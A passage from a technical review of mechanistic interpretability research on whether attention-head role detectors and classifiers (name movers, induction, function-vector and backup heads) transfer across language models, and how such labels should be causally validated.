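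Other heads may also have compensated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Xu's next experiment supports this. Removing only the S-inhibition candidates left accuracy at about 57%, but removing the name-mover candidates as well cut it to 37.6% and made Pythia score the wrong name slightly higher on average. Tigges and colleagues, who also tested whether heads copy names, found name movers that mattered in Pythia models of several sizes. So Xu's result is better evidence against this attention screen than against the role recurring in Pythia.

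Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition candidates barely changed accuracy but reduced the average logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. OLMoE ranks some other word above both names on about 41% of prompts, so accuracy isn't a clean measure of how well it chooses between them. If we count the logit difference, the S-inhibition screen found heads that matter in all three models. The evidence for transfer is therefore stronger than the table suggests, although the ten-draw controls cover only accuracy.

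### Which GPT-2 failed the IOI task?

Xu chose models with about a billion active parameters partly because "GPT-2 124M" couldn't do IOI. Its top answer was the right name on only 13% of prompts, and it ranked the right name above the other name on 57%. This would be very odd for GPT-2 small, the model in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues found the IOI circuit.

This is almost certainly because Xu tested a different model. In the companion work on the three-step recipe, Xu lists "GPT-2 124M" as a model trained with nanoGPT, an open-source training program, on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The original IOI study and Zhang and colleagues both found that OpenAI's model of the same size gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in more than 99% of cases. The failure therefore doesn't show that models of this size can't do IOI.

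Because of the mix-up, the four screens were also not run on OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which would have been a useful check. Researchers already know the roles of many heads in that model, so the results would have shown how many of those heads the screens find.

### The other three tasks and the mixture-of-experts hypothesis

The other tasks are completing a range of years with a later year ("greater-than"), continuing sequences such as days or numbers ("successor"), and recalling which of two people lives in which city ("variable binding"). For each, Xu added a screen based on the attention the task seems to require. The table shows the screen Xu considers most important for each task and the change in accuracy, in points.

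| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
| Greater-than | Task screen, −69 | No clear effect | Previous-token, −6 |
| Successor | Task screen, −38 | Task screen, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Task screen, +37 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

Xu says that no two of the 12 cases share a leading screen with a similar effect. That seems too strong for variable binding, where previous-token heads lead in both OLMo and OLMoE with fairly similar drops.

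Some of the other entries are also uncertain. OLMo's 81-point drop on the successor task came from removing five heads in the first layer, where removing five random heads caused a 57.5-point drop on average. In Pythia, the top successor candidate was head 3.5, which gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one. The screen compares attention to the current token with attention to the remaining positions, which get almost none from this head, so even 7% produces a high score. Gould and colleagues' weight-based score measures what a head writes and could give a different result.

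For variable binding, a correction to the task screen worked in Pythia but not in OLMo. In Pythia, removing the five heads the screen originally chose raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. Four of them were mainly attention sinks. When Xu excluded attention sinks and removed the top five remaining heads, accuracy fell by 16 points, as expected for heads that support the task. In OLMo, removing the heads chosen after the same exclusion had almost no effect. All five of OLMo's original candidates were attention sinks, and three of them did help with the task.

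The share of heads that are specialised isn't constant across families either. Xu reports that it stays at 17% to 19% over a range of sizes. One measure counts the heads with more induction selectivity than 99% of random targets. By that measure, the share is about 18% in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but in the three larger models it is 26% (Pythia 1B), 5% (OLMo) and 27% (OLMoE). Xu therefore limits the claim of a stable share to models of similar family and size.

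OLMoE replaces each MLP block with 64 smaller networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. In its column, previous-token heads lead on three of the four tasks, so Xu hypothesizes that mixture-of-experts models of this size rely on such heads as a base for complex tasks. IOI would be an exception because it mainly requires copying a name.

The evidence for this claim is thin and comes from a single training run of one model. On greater-than, removing eight previous-token heads lowered performance by 6.0 points and removing five task-specific heads lowered it by 4.6, but removing the task-specific heads changed the logit difference more. On variable binding, OLMo shows the same pattern even though it has no experts. The two models therefore differ clearly only on the successor task. Xu calls the claim a starting hypothesis and suggests testing it on other mixture-of-experts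 models, such as Mixtral and DBRX.

### One classifier for roles in logical reasoning

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied one hand-written classifier to two sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models evaluated prompts such as "A is True, B is False, (A and B) is". The classifier distinguishes three roles:

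- *Splitting* heads attend to the commas between statements.
- *Transmission* heads gather information within a statement and carry it to the end.
- *Fact-retrieval* heads attend from the question or the logical expression back to "True" or "False".

Each role has a fixed formula that scores a head from standardised attention statistics, and the head gets the label with the highest score. The fact-retrieval score depends mainly on how much a head attends to the facts. It also rises if one token receives a large share of the attention, or if the attention pattern is consistent between two halves of the data. It falls if the head attends within clauses or to boundaries, or spreads its attention widely. Each of these smaller terms has at most a fifth of the weight given to attention to the facts.

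Chen and colleagues found all three roles in every model. This is weak evidence that the roles recur, because the classifier assigns one of the three roles to every head it receives, with no option for "none of these". Standardising the statistics also makes it likely that some heads will score highest for each role.

Ablation gave clear results only in Qwen3. In Qwen3-14B, the probability gap between the right and wrong answers fell by 0.24 after removing eight fact-retrieval heads, 0.34 after removing eight transmission heads and 0.09 after removing eight splitting heads. Removing random heads slightly increased the gap.

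In Llama, removing eight transmission heads lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 55.2%. Removing eight splitting heads, or 64 of either type, also left it at 55.2%. The damaged model may have been giving the same answer to every prompt. Accuracy had only five points to fall, so it could hardly have shown a difference between the roles. In Mistral, removing eight transmission heads cut accuracy from 99.4% to 45.2%, but removing random heads also did severe damage.

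The Qwen3 result is also less convincing than it looks. Before assigning any roles, Chen and colleagues selected heads whose removal hurt the model's answers, and they drew the random heads from outside that selection. Removing labelled heads would therefore tend to do more damage than removing random ones, even if the three labels were shuffled. Differences between the roles are better evidence, and removing splitting heads did usually hurt the answers less than removing the other two kinds.

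### Cognitive heads

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for much broader roles, such as retrieval, knowledge recall and inference, in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. They divided 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones and labelled each with the mental function it requires. For each model, they trained a new classifier to predict this label from its heads' outputs. They then ranked the heads by their contribution to the prediction and called the top ones "cognitive heads".

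Many of the selected heads were important. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the retrieval heads left only 8% of answers to retrieval questions essentially unchanged, compared with 85% when random heads were suppressed. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 38% and 75%. But in Llama-3.2-3B, suppressing the heads selected for maths did less damage than suppressing random ones, leaving 80% of answers unchanged compared with 70%.

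The labels aren't always specific either. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the retrieval heads disrupted knowledge recall slightly more than suppressing the recall heads did.

Ma and colleagues refitted the classifier for each model, so their study can show only that similar roles recur. A classifier fitted to one model would be hard to apply to another anyway, because its inputs are head outputs in that model's own coordinates. Pinier and colleagues avoided this problem by using attention templates, which they froze and applied to 17 models.

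### Models without attention heads

State-space models such as Mamba predict text without attention heads. Each layer keeps a running state of fixed size and updates it at every token. In simplified form,

h(*i*) = a(*i*) · h(*i* − 1) + b(*i*)

Here h(*i*) is the state after token *i*, a(*i*) determines how much of the old state remains, and b(*i*) is the new information. Before each update, a short convolution mixes the current token's vector with the vectors of the previous few tokens.

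There are no attention shares in this formula, so a prefix-matching score or a classifier of attention maps has no direct input. Researchers can construct a substitute by expanding the formula. What token *j* still contributes to the state at a later token *i* is

a(*i*) · a(*i* − 1) · … · a(*j* + 1) · b(*j*)

Calculating this for every pair of tokens gives a table much like an attention map. But the entries don't have to sum to one, and each channel of the state has its own table, so a threshold designed for attention heads wouldn't transfer.

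*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) compares Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, which has the same tokenizer and training data. It uses sparse autoencoders to break both models' activations into features, then pairs each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature that correlates with it most. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between Pythia and a copy trained from another seed, and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did.

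The matches tended to lie at the same relative depth, and a comparison with RWKV, another alternative to the transformer, gave similar results. But single neurons showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba. The closest feature matches were mostly simple, such as features that respond to one particular word, so the average is weaker evidence about complex features. Features also aren't component roles, and two models could represent the same information but compute it differently.

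Wang, Ge and colleagues found that Mamba has an induction circuit much like a transformer's. In a text of the form A B … A, a transformer's previous-token head writes information about A into the vector of B. Mamba's convolution often causes it to store information about a token in its state one position late, so information about A can enter the state at B, as induction requires, without a previous-token head. A detector that looked for this information at A's own position would miss it.

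*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Mamba and transformer circuits had an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and 5% of features were transferable between the two. This suggests that features active on the same text may have different functions. Determining how much of the gap comes from the architecture would require the same scores for two transformers trained from different seeds, the comparison that makes the 0.74 above informative.

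Part of the behavioural test for induction still works in a state-space model. Researchers can check whether the model continues repeated random tokens, then ablate or patch parts of it to locate where this happens. But the resulting labels would apply to layers or groups of channels, which don't correspond directly to the labelled heads of a transformer.

The usual induction score is easier to misread in hybrid models, which combine attention layers with state-space layers, because it covers only the attention heads. A hybrid model with few induction heads may be poor at induction, or its state-space layers may perform induction instead. Measuring its accuracy on repeated random tokens with and without the attention layers would help distinguish these cases.

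## Does a matching signature mean a matching causal function?

An attention head with a matching signature may do something other than what its label says, or it may do what the label says but contribute little to the model's behaviour. Ablation, the usual check on a transferred label, is not enough on its own to determine whether either is true.

### Four kinds of evidence for a role

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four findings that researchers often treat as one:

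1. *Necessity*: removing the head damages the behaviour.
2. *Decodability*: a simple classifier can read task information from the head's activation, such as whether the prompt asks for addition or subtraction.
3. *Repair*: after an ablation, putting the head's original activation back undoes the damage.
4. *Cross-prompt transfer*: moving the activation into another prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's computation there. (This moves an activation between prompts, not a classifier between models.)

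The fourth finding is the most demanding, and none of the first three implies it. If a head's output means "add", it should also make the model add in other prompts.

A head can be necessary because it supplies something general, such as a constant that later layers depend on. An activation can also contain information that no later layer uses. In Quirke's data, random heads from the same layers revealed the type of task at least as well as the heads selected for their importance.

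Repair is weaker evidence than it appears. Restoring a head's activation at every position recreates the original run, which guarantees full repair. Restoring it at only some positions shows where in the text the model depends on the head, but not which part of the head's output matters there, because the whole output is restored.

### A clock-time head in Qwen

Quirke's main example is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answering questions about what time it will be, or was, a number of hours from a given time. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on these questions and by at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of question.

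The leading head is 0.0. Restoring its activation in the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it, while restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%. This suggests that the model uses this head while processing the question, which would be expected if the head registered whether to add or subtract.

Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. On its own, this looks like a successful transfer of "add".

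In the control, the activation came from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the receiving prompt, so there was no new operation to carry over. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer still rose by 1.338, more than before. Other candidate answers, including impossible ones, also became more likely. The activation seems to carry general content from its prompt, and the evidence doesn't support calling head 0.0 an "addition head".

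### Results in three models

Quirke ran similar tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table shows the single heads that the model needs mainly while reading the prompt. The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the source prompt's answer.

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired from the prompt | Change after moving the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 |
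| Llama, odd/even and primes | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 8.11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 6.4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 8.1 | 95% | +0.126 |

None of the six transferred its computation. Only the first and last had a clear positive effect, and a control had a larger effect in both cases. For Mistral's 8.1, the comparison with the control uses the gap between the source answer and the correct answer. Sets of five heads in Mistral also failed on dates and comparisons.

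Some of these failures are unsurprising. A classifier using the activation of Mistral's head 8.1 correctly identified which of five comparisons a prompt requested only 4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. There was little reason to expect that activation to turn a "smallest" question into a "largest" one.

A test on two-step arithmetic in Qwen, such as (*a* + *b*) × *c*, separates decodability from transfer more clearly. Quirke found a direction in the residual stream that strongly distinguished addition from subtraction in the first step. Steering the model's activations along this direction never produced the other operation's answer, in 32 attempts each way. Steering one of the two ways hardly affected the output, so that failure is weaker evidence.

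The negative results are limited because Quirke ran the full transfer test with controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, using 25 questions per task.

The positive controls, which check that the method can detect a real effect, also worked only in narrow settings. In Qwen, injecting a known task representation raised success from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. It had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite, which is closer to what the head tests required. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, the method overrode the requested operation in only one of three training runs.

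Quirke therefore leaves open the possibility that these models have a movable representation of the operation, perhaps spread over many components. Variengien and Winsor did move a request from one prompt to another, but they did so by copying the whole residual stream at a middle layer.

Not every role needs the fourth test. The label "previous-token head" describes only where a head attends, so there is no computation to move. The test matters for labels such as "addition head", which describe a head as selecting or carrying a particular computation.

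### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Function-vector heads pass a version of the fourth test by definition. These heads write a compact representation of a task, and adding it to another prompt can make the model perform that task. Researchers have proposed both function-vector heads and induction heads as candidates for the main mechanism of few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

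Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used the standard induction score on repeated random tokens. For the function-vector (FV) score, they took a task such as naming opposites and did the following for each head:

1. Average the head's output over prompts with correct examples.
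2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1.

FV score = P(right answer after replacement) − P(right answer before)

If the replacement raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 14%, the score is 0.04. Yin and Steinhardt averaged this score over many tasks.

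They labelled the top 2% of heads on the induction score as induction heads and the top 2% on the FV score as FV heads. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores are still related, since in most models FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the FV score.

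The induction threshold matters because a looser one, such as the top 10%, would label many FV heads as induction heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, while the 90th to 95th percentile covers roughly ranks 50 to 100.

The correlation also confounds ablation experiments. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they left the top FV heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

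The gap grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Induction scores were much the same across sizes, so an induction detector could work equally well on a small and a large model even though the heads it finds matter much less for few-shot learning in the large one.

Induction heads still help larger models use a longer context. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much it gains from the added context. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gain more than removing FV heads did, although the difference shrank with size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found, in three more models, that FV heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy and induction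 heads more for the gain from context.

An induction head can also become an FV head during training. In the Pythia models, many future FV heads had high induction scores early on, but these fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suspect that learning induction helps models develop the FV mechanism, but they haven't tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

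### Stronger signatures without better performance

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training a model to have stronger ones should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models of 130 million to 1 billion parameters. They mixed short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, into ordinary training text. Every model of a given size received the same amount of training.

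Training on copied sequences reliably increased induction activity, but few-shot performance on standard benchmarks hardly changed. On simpler tasks, such as picking the next item in a series, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This hurt few-shot learning more than removing random heads did, and the models trained only on natural text had the largest relative drop. The extra training had apparently spread induction over more heads, so those models depended less on the strongest ones. Ranking the models by their induction scores would therefore misrepresent how much each relies on its top induction heads.

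Correctly labeling an attention head as an induction head doesn't show whether the model relies on it for a given task, whether other heads could replace it, or whether it also has a more important function.

### Backup heads

Ablation can make an important head look unimportant because other heads take over, as with GPT-2 small's name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer can make another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that models also compensate when many of the individual heads in later layers are removed, though usually incompletely.

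In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup name movers in GPT-2 small take over from the three name movers. Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit margin for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

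*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two processes cause this repair. When the name movers are removed, backup heads attend more to the name and copy it, and the negative heads attend to it less and so suppress it less. The second process makes the right answer more likely even though no head takes over the name movers' function.

Single ablations can miss both the main head and its backup. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", and a backup adds whatever is missing from 3. Removing either one leaves their combined contribution at 3, so each seems useless, even though removing both reduces it to 0.

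Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice:

growth = (effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

In the example, the backup scores 3 − 0 = 3, while a head that never contributes scores 0. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best standard importance score from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues tried other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

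The method worked less well in eight other models. The additional induction heads it found mattered more than random heads in all eight, but it beat the simpler choice, taking the heads with the next-highest induction scores, in only five.

Backups make it hard to validate labels in larger models. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) measured how much better models predict the second copy of a random sequence than the first. The table shows how much of this gain disappeared after removing the five heads with the highest induction scores, and after removing a wider group of heads chosen because their weights suggest that they communicate.

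| Model | Top five induction heads | Wider group | As many random heads from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 61% | 95% (30 heads) | 2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 5% | 93% (47 heads) | 2% |
| GPT-2 large | 4% | 109% (184 heads) | 24% |
| Pythia-160M | 60% | 86% (25 heads) | 7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41% | 97% (443 heads) | 3% |

(A figure above 100% means that the model predicted the second copy worse than the first.)

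The result for the wider group in GPT-2 medium suggests that other heads can perform the same function as the five labeled ones, so ablating only those five could make it look as if the detector had failed to transfer. Five heads are also a much smaller share of a larger model, but this can't fully explain the five-head result, because ablating five of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B still eliminated 41% of the gain.

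The wider groups include more than backup induction heads. In GPT-2 small, for example, the group includes previous-token head 4.11. In the two largest models, the groups contain a quarter or more of all heads, so those results provide little evidence about which heads are responsible.

Backups may also explain why removing Pythia's apparent name movers did no harm. *HydraHead* (2026) calls a head critical if removing it changes a test score by at least 0.01, and acknowledges that this criterion underestimates heads with backups. The interchangeable circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are a separate problem, because they exist before anyone removes a head.

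Classifiers based on signatures can do better than ablation at identifying backup heads. A backup head's weights contain its ability to copy names even while other heads do the copying, which is why MAPS could detect six of GPT-2 small's eight backup heads. A researcher who used single-head ablation as the ground truth would count these correct labels as errors. Ablating likely substitutes together, as well as one at a time, would make the test fairer.

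### Testing for a shared mechanism without naming it

All these tests start from a proposed role. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead ask whether two models solve a task in the same way, without first describing how either does it. Their method, Congruity, works as follows:

1. In each model, find heads that don't matter for the task. Create variants of the model by changing those heads' outputs, which should leave its mechanism intact.
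2. Run the models on the task and save their internal activations. Measure the distance between two sets of activations by how poorly a linear map converts one into the other.
3. Check whether a model is closer to its own variant or to the other model. Repeat this many times, in both directions.

If the two models share a mechanism, the model's own variant should be closer only about half the time. With *p* as the share of comparisons in which it is closer,

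congruity = 1 − |2*p* − 1|

A *p* of 0.5 gives a congruity of 1, and a *p* of 0.9 gives 0.2. If the model's own variant is always closer, the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose mechanisms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four programs that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, then made 100 transformers for each program, with different sizes and weights. Models running the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding programs. The score can therefore reflect partial similarity as well as exact matches.

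They then applied it to the IOI task in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. Earlier circuit studies also found consistent circuits within each family and some differences between the families.

The agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that a difference in mechanism caused the gap. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data, tokenizer and position encoding, any of which could make their activations less alike. A better test would include two families known to share a mechanism, or two models from one family known to use different ones. Two pairs of GPT-2 and Pythia models had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

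The method still needs some analysis of each model, because the researcher must know which heads are unimportant for the task, but this is easier than tracing and naming a whole circuit. The result also depends on which changes the researcher counts as leaving the mechanism intact, and therefore on how detailed the researcher's description of the mechanism is.

Congruity could provide a check on role classifiers that doesn't depend on their own labels. Suppose a name-mover detector built on GPT-2 small finds three candidate heads in a new model. A high Congruity score on the IOI task would make it more plausible that the new model has real name movers, while a low score would be a reason to trace the circuit again. But Congruity gives one score for a whole task, so it can't show whether the detector picked the right three heads.

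## What transfer failures mean for automated interpretability

Causal tests take little compute for one head but a lot for a whole model. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so removing each one in turn and rerunning a benchmark takes 1,024 evaluations. Working out what each head does takes even longer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent built for this purpose, which needed an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. At that rate, covering every head in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 14,500 calls for a single task.

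Role classifiers could reduce this work by labeling every head in a new model with almost no compute, so that researchers run causal tests only on the flagged heads. Katzy and colleagues propose using AP-MAE, which took under 100 GPU-hours to train, as such a filter. Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed LEMON to avoid annotating new data for each new model.

Causal screening now needs less compute too, which narrows the advantage of classifiers. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed random sets of heads and used a regression to estimate how much each head contributed. With 100 evaluations of Llama-3.1-8B, they found five heads whose removal lowered accuracy on school maths by 41 percentage points on average. Removing the five heads with the largest individual effects lowered it by 48. But the regression method found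 only a third of those five heads, or about half with 300 evaluations. It also assumes that the effects of removing heads roughly add up, which isn't true of heads with backups, and it doesn't show what role a head has.

### Three failures and their remedies

A transferred classifier can fail for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
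| The role is absent | The model can't do the task, or causal tests find no head with that function | Report that the role is missing; adjusting the classifier won't help |
| The role is present but its signature has shifted | Causal tests find heads with that function, but they score low | Move the threshold or retrain on heads from the new model |
| The signature is present but the function differs | Heads score high but fail causal tests of the function | Measure what the heads write, and confirm labels causally |

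The smaller Chinchilla models, for example, probably had no "correct letter" heads for a classifier to find.

A component's role is harder to recognise when its signature shifts. When Chen and colleagues changed the order of their logic prompts, the number of heads they classified as splitting heads rose from 66 to 116 in Qwen3-8B and from 87 to 170 in Qwen3-14B, although each model's weights stayed the same. The counts alone don't show whether the same heads did the same work with different attention patterns or the models used their heads differently.

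When a head has the right signature, the causal test has to match the role. Bair and colleagues found that removing head 1.29 from Llama-3.1-8B lowered maths accuracy by 81 points, but also lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by 38 points and made the model repeat itself. The maths result alone does not show that the head is specific to maths, and they call it a universal head. Quirke's matched controls address the same problem by separating a specific computation from general content.

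### Why a 95% accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Even a classifier that transfers well can give mostly wrong labels if the role is rare. Suppose a name-mover detector has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 95% of name movers, and a specificity of 95%, so it correctly clears 95% of other heads. If 3 of a model's 144 heads are name movers, it will flag on average

0.95 × 3 = 2.85 name movers

0.05 × 141 = 7.05 other heads

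Its precision, the share of flagged heads that are name movers, is 2.85/9.9, or about 29%. The table shows the same calculation for a larger model and for a more common role. The last row uses the frequency of the usual induction pattern in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

| Heads | Heads with the role | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 3 | 2.85 | 7.05 | 29% |
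| 1,024 | 6 | 5.7 | 50.9 | 10% |
| 1,088 | 100 | 95 | 49.4 | 66% |

Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. The detector classifies 95% of heads correctly in every row, but in the second row a rule that never flagged any head would classify 99.4% correctly.

This detector is still a useful filter for the model with 1,024 heads. Researchers would have to test only about 57 heads, which would include 5.7 of the six name movers on average. Its labels cannot be relied on without those tests, though, because nine out of ten flagged heads are not name movers. To reach 90% precision at the same sensitivity, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,600 of the heads that are not name movers.

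### What a few labelled heads can fix

Some of the error is easy to correct. If name movers made up half of the classifier's training examples, a flagged head in that set had a 95% chance of being one. In the new model, the odds that a head is a name mover are 6 to 1,018 before the classifier is applied. A flag multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which gives 114 to 1,018, or a chance of about 10%. Researchers who know roughly how common the role is can make this correction without changing the classifier.

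Labelled heads from the new model can also show where the threshold should be. If name movers scored around 0.6 in the old model but two or three confirmed name movers score around 0.3 in the new one, the old threshold is probably too high.

A few labels aren't enough to show that the new threshold produces few false alarms. If researchers check 20 heads that aren't name movers and all of them score below the threshold, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), or about 140 false alarms among 1,018 heads.

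Finding name movers to label is also difficult. A random sample of 50 heads would include one only about a quarter of the time. Testing the highest-scoring heads is more efficient, but it misses name movers that score low because their signature has changed.

### How to test transfer properly

A good test of transfer would exclude whole models from the training data, because a classifier trained on some of a model's heads can label the rest using patterns specific to that model.

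Close relatives of the training models should be left out too. Bair and colleagues found that heads 0.31, 1.29 and 1.31 are universal heads in both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the smaller model as distilled from the larger one. Distillation alone wouldn't preserve the heads' numbers, so the smaller model probably inherited some weights as well. Transferring a classifier between these two models would therefore be much easier than transferring it to a new family.

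The reference labels should come from causal tests, not from the score under test. Knowing that a component belongs to a task's circuit isn't enough to establish its role. For example, Li and Subramani found that one search method returned identical circuits for IOI and a Boolean logic task in a Gemma-2 model.

Published labels also need checking. Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head on the IOI task. Haklay and colleagues found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time in 150 examples of more general text.

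Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require role labels. They swap the query-key weights of two heads in the same model, then separately swap their output-value weights, and measure how much the model's predictions change. The change should be small if the heads have the same role. They used these measurements to score how cohesive groups of heads are, on a scale from −1 to 1. Published groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21 on five circuits, while random groupings averaged −0.28 to −0.18. The published roles therefore reflect real similarities, but by this measure the boundaries between them are not sharp.

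The test set should include every head in the held-out models, with an "other" class for heads that have none of the roles. A test on labelled heads alone would leave out most of the possible false alarms.

The classifier should also have to beat simple baselines, such as always predicting "other", predicting the role from relative layer depth, and applying a hand-written attention score. If it can't beat the depth baseline, it may have learned little more than the depth at which each role usually appears.

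Results should be reported separately for each role and each kind of shift, such as a new seed, size or family. Otherwise, success on previous-token heads could hide failure on S-inhibition heads. The test would also need many models, because if a model has six name movers, missing one lowers sensitivity by 17 percentage points.

### Models with known circuits

Causal labels for naturally trained models will always be somewhat uncertain. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, avoided this by training 86 small transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance. Most of the circuits came from programs compiled with Tracr. The training combined three goals:

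1. Replace one variable in the program with its value from another input, and do the same to the matching component of the transformer. Train the transformer to give the same answer as the altered program.
2. Replace the activation of a component that isn't part of the intended circuit. Penalise the transformer if its answer changes.
3. Train the transformer to give the right answer when nothing has been replaced.

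Only the second goal is new. Without it, components outside the intended circuit could perform part of the computation. The trained weights also look much more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's do.

The circuits aren't perfectly isolated, however. Replacing outside components with their averages didn't change the answers, but setting them to zero did. The models also had very small gradients, perhaps because of how Gupta and colleagues trained them, and these small gradients may have put some gradient-based search methods at a disadvantage.

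InterpBench can give role classifiers reliable labels for simple roles such as counting tokens or copying from a fixed position. But its models are tiny, and each performs only one task. In the simplified IOI model, each role belongs to a whole layer of four heads, so individual name movers have no labels. Testing on these models can reveal that a classifier needs fixing, but a classifier that passes might still fail on Llama.

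### Language-model agents that label circuits

Another approach is to have an AI agent analyse each new model from scratch. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested this on 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. They used the original programs to assign each component one of five roles, and left out IOI because agents might remember the published answer.

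| Role | Type of component | Function | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP block | Transforms the value at each position separately | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP block | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP block | Detects a property of the current token | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | 32 |
| Router | Attention head | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

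The agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It observes each component's activity, proposes a function, then writes and runs code for a causal test. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE makes another, up to three in total. It sees the five roles only after this testing, and then chooses one. Khan and colleagues also scored its written descriptions from 0 to 1, using two AI judges whose scores agreed well with human ratings.

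| Model running the agent | Correct role | Description score | Code that ran without errors | API cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 93% | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 80% | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 52% | $0.92 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 62% | None (self-hosted) |

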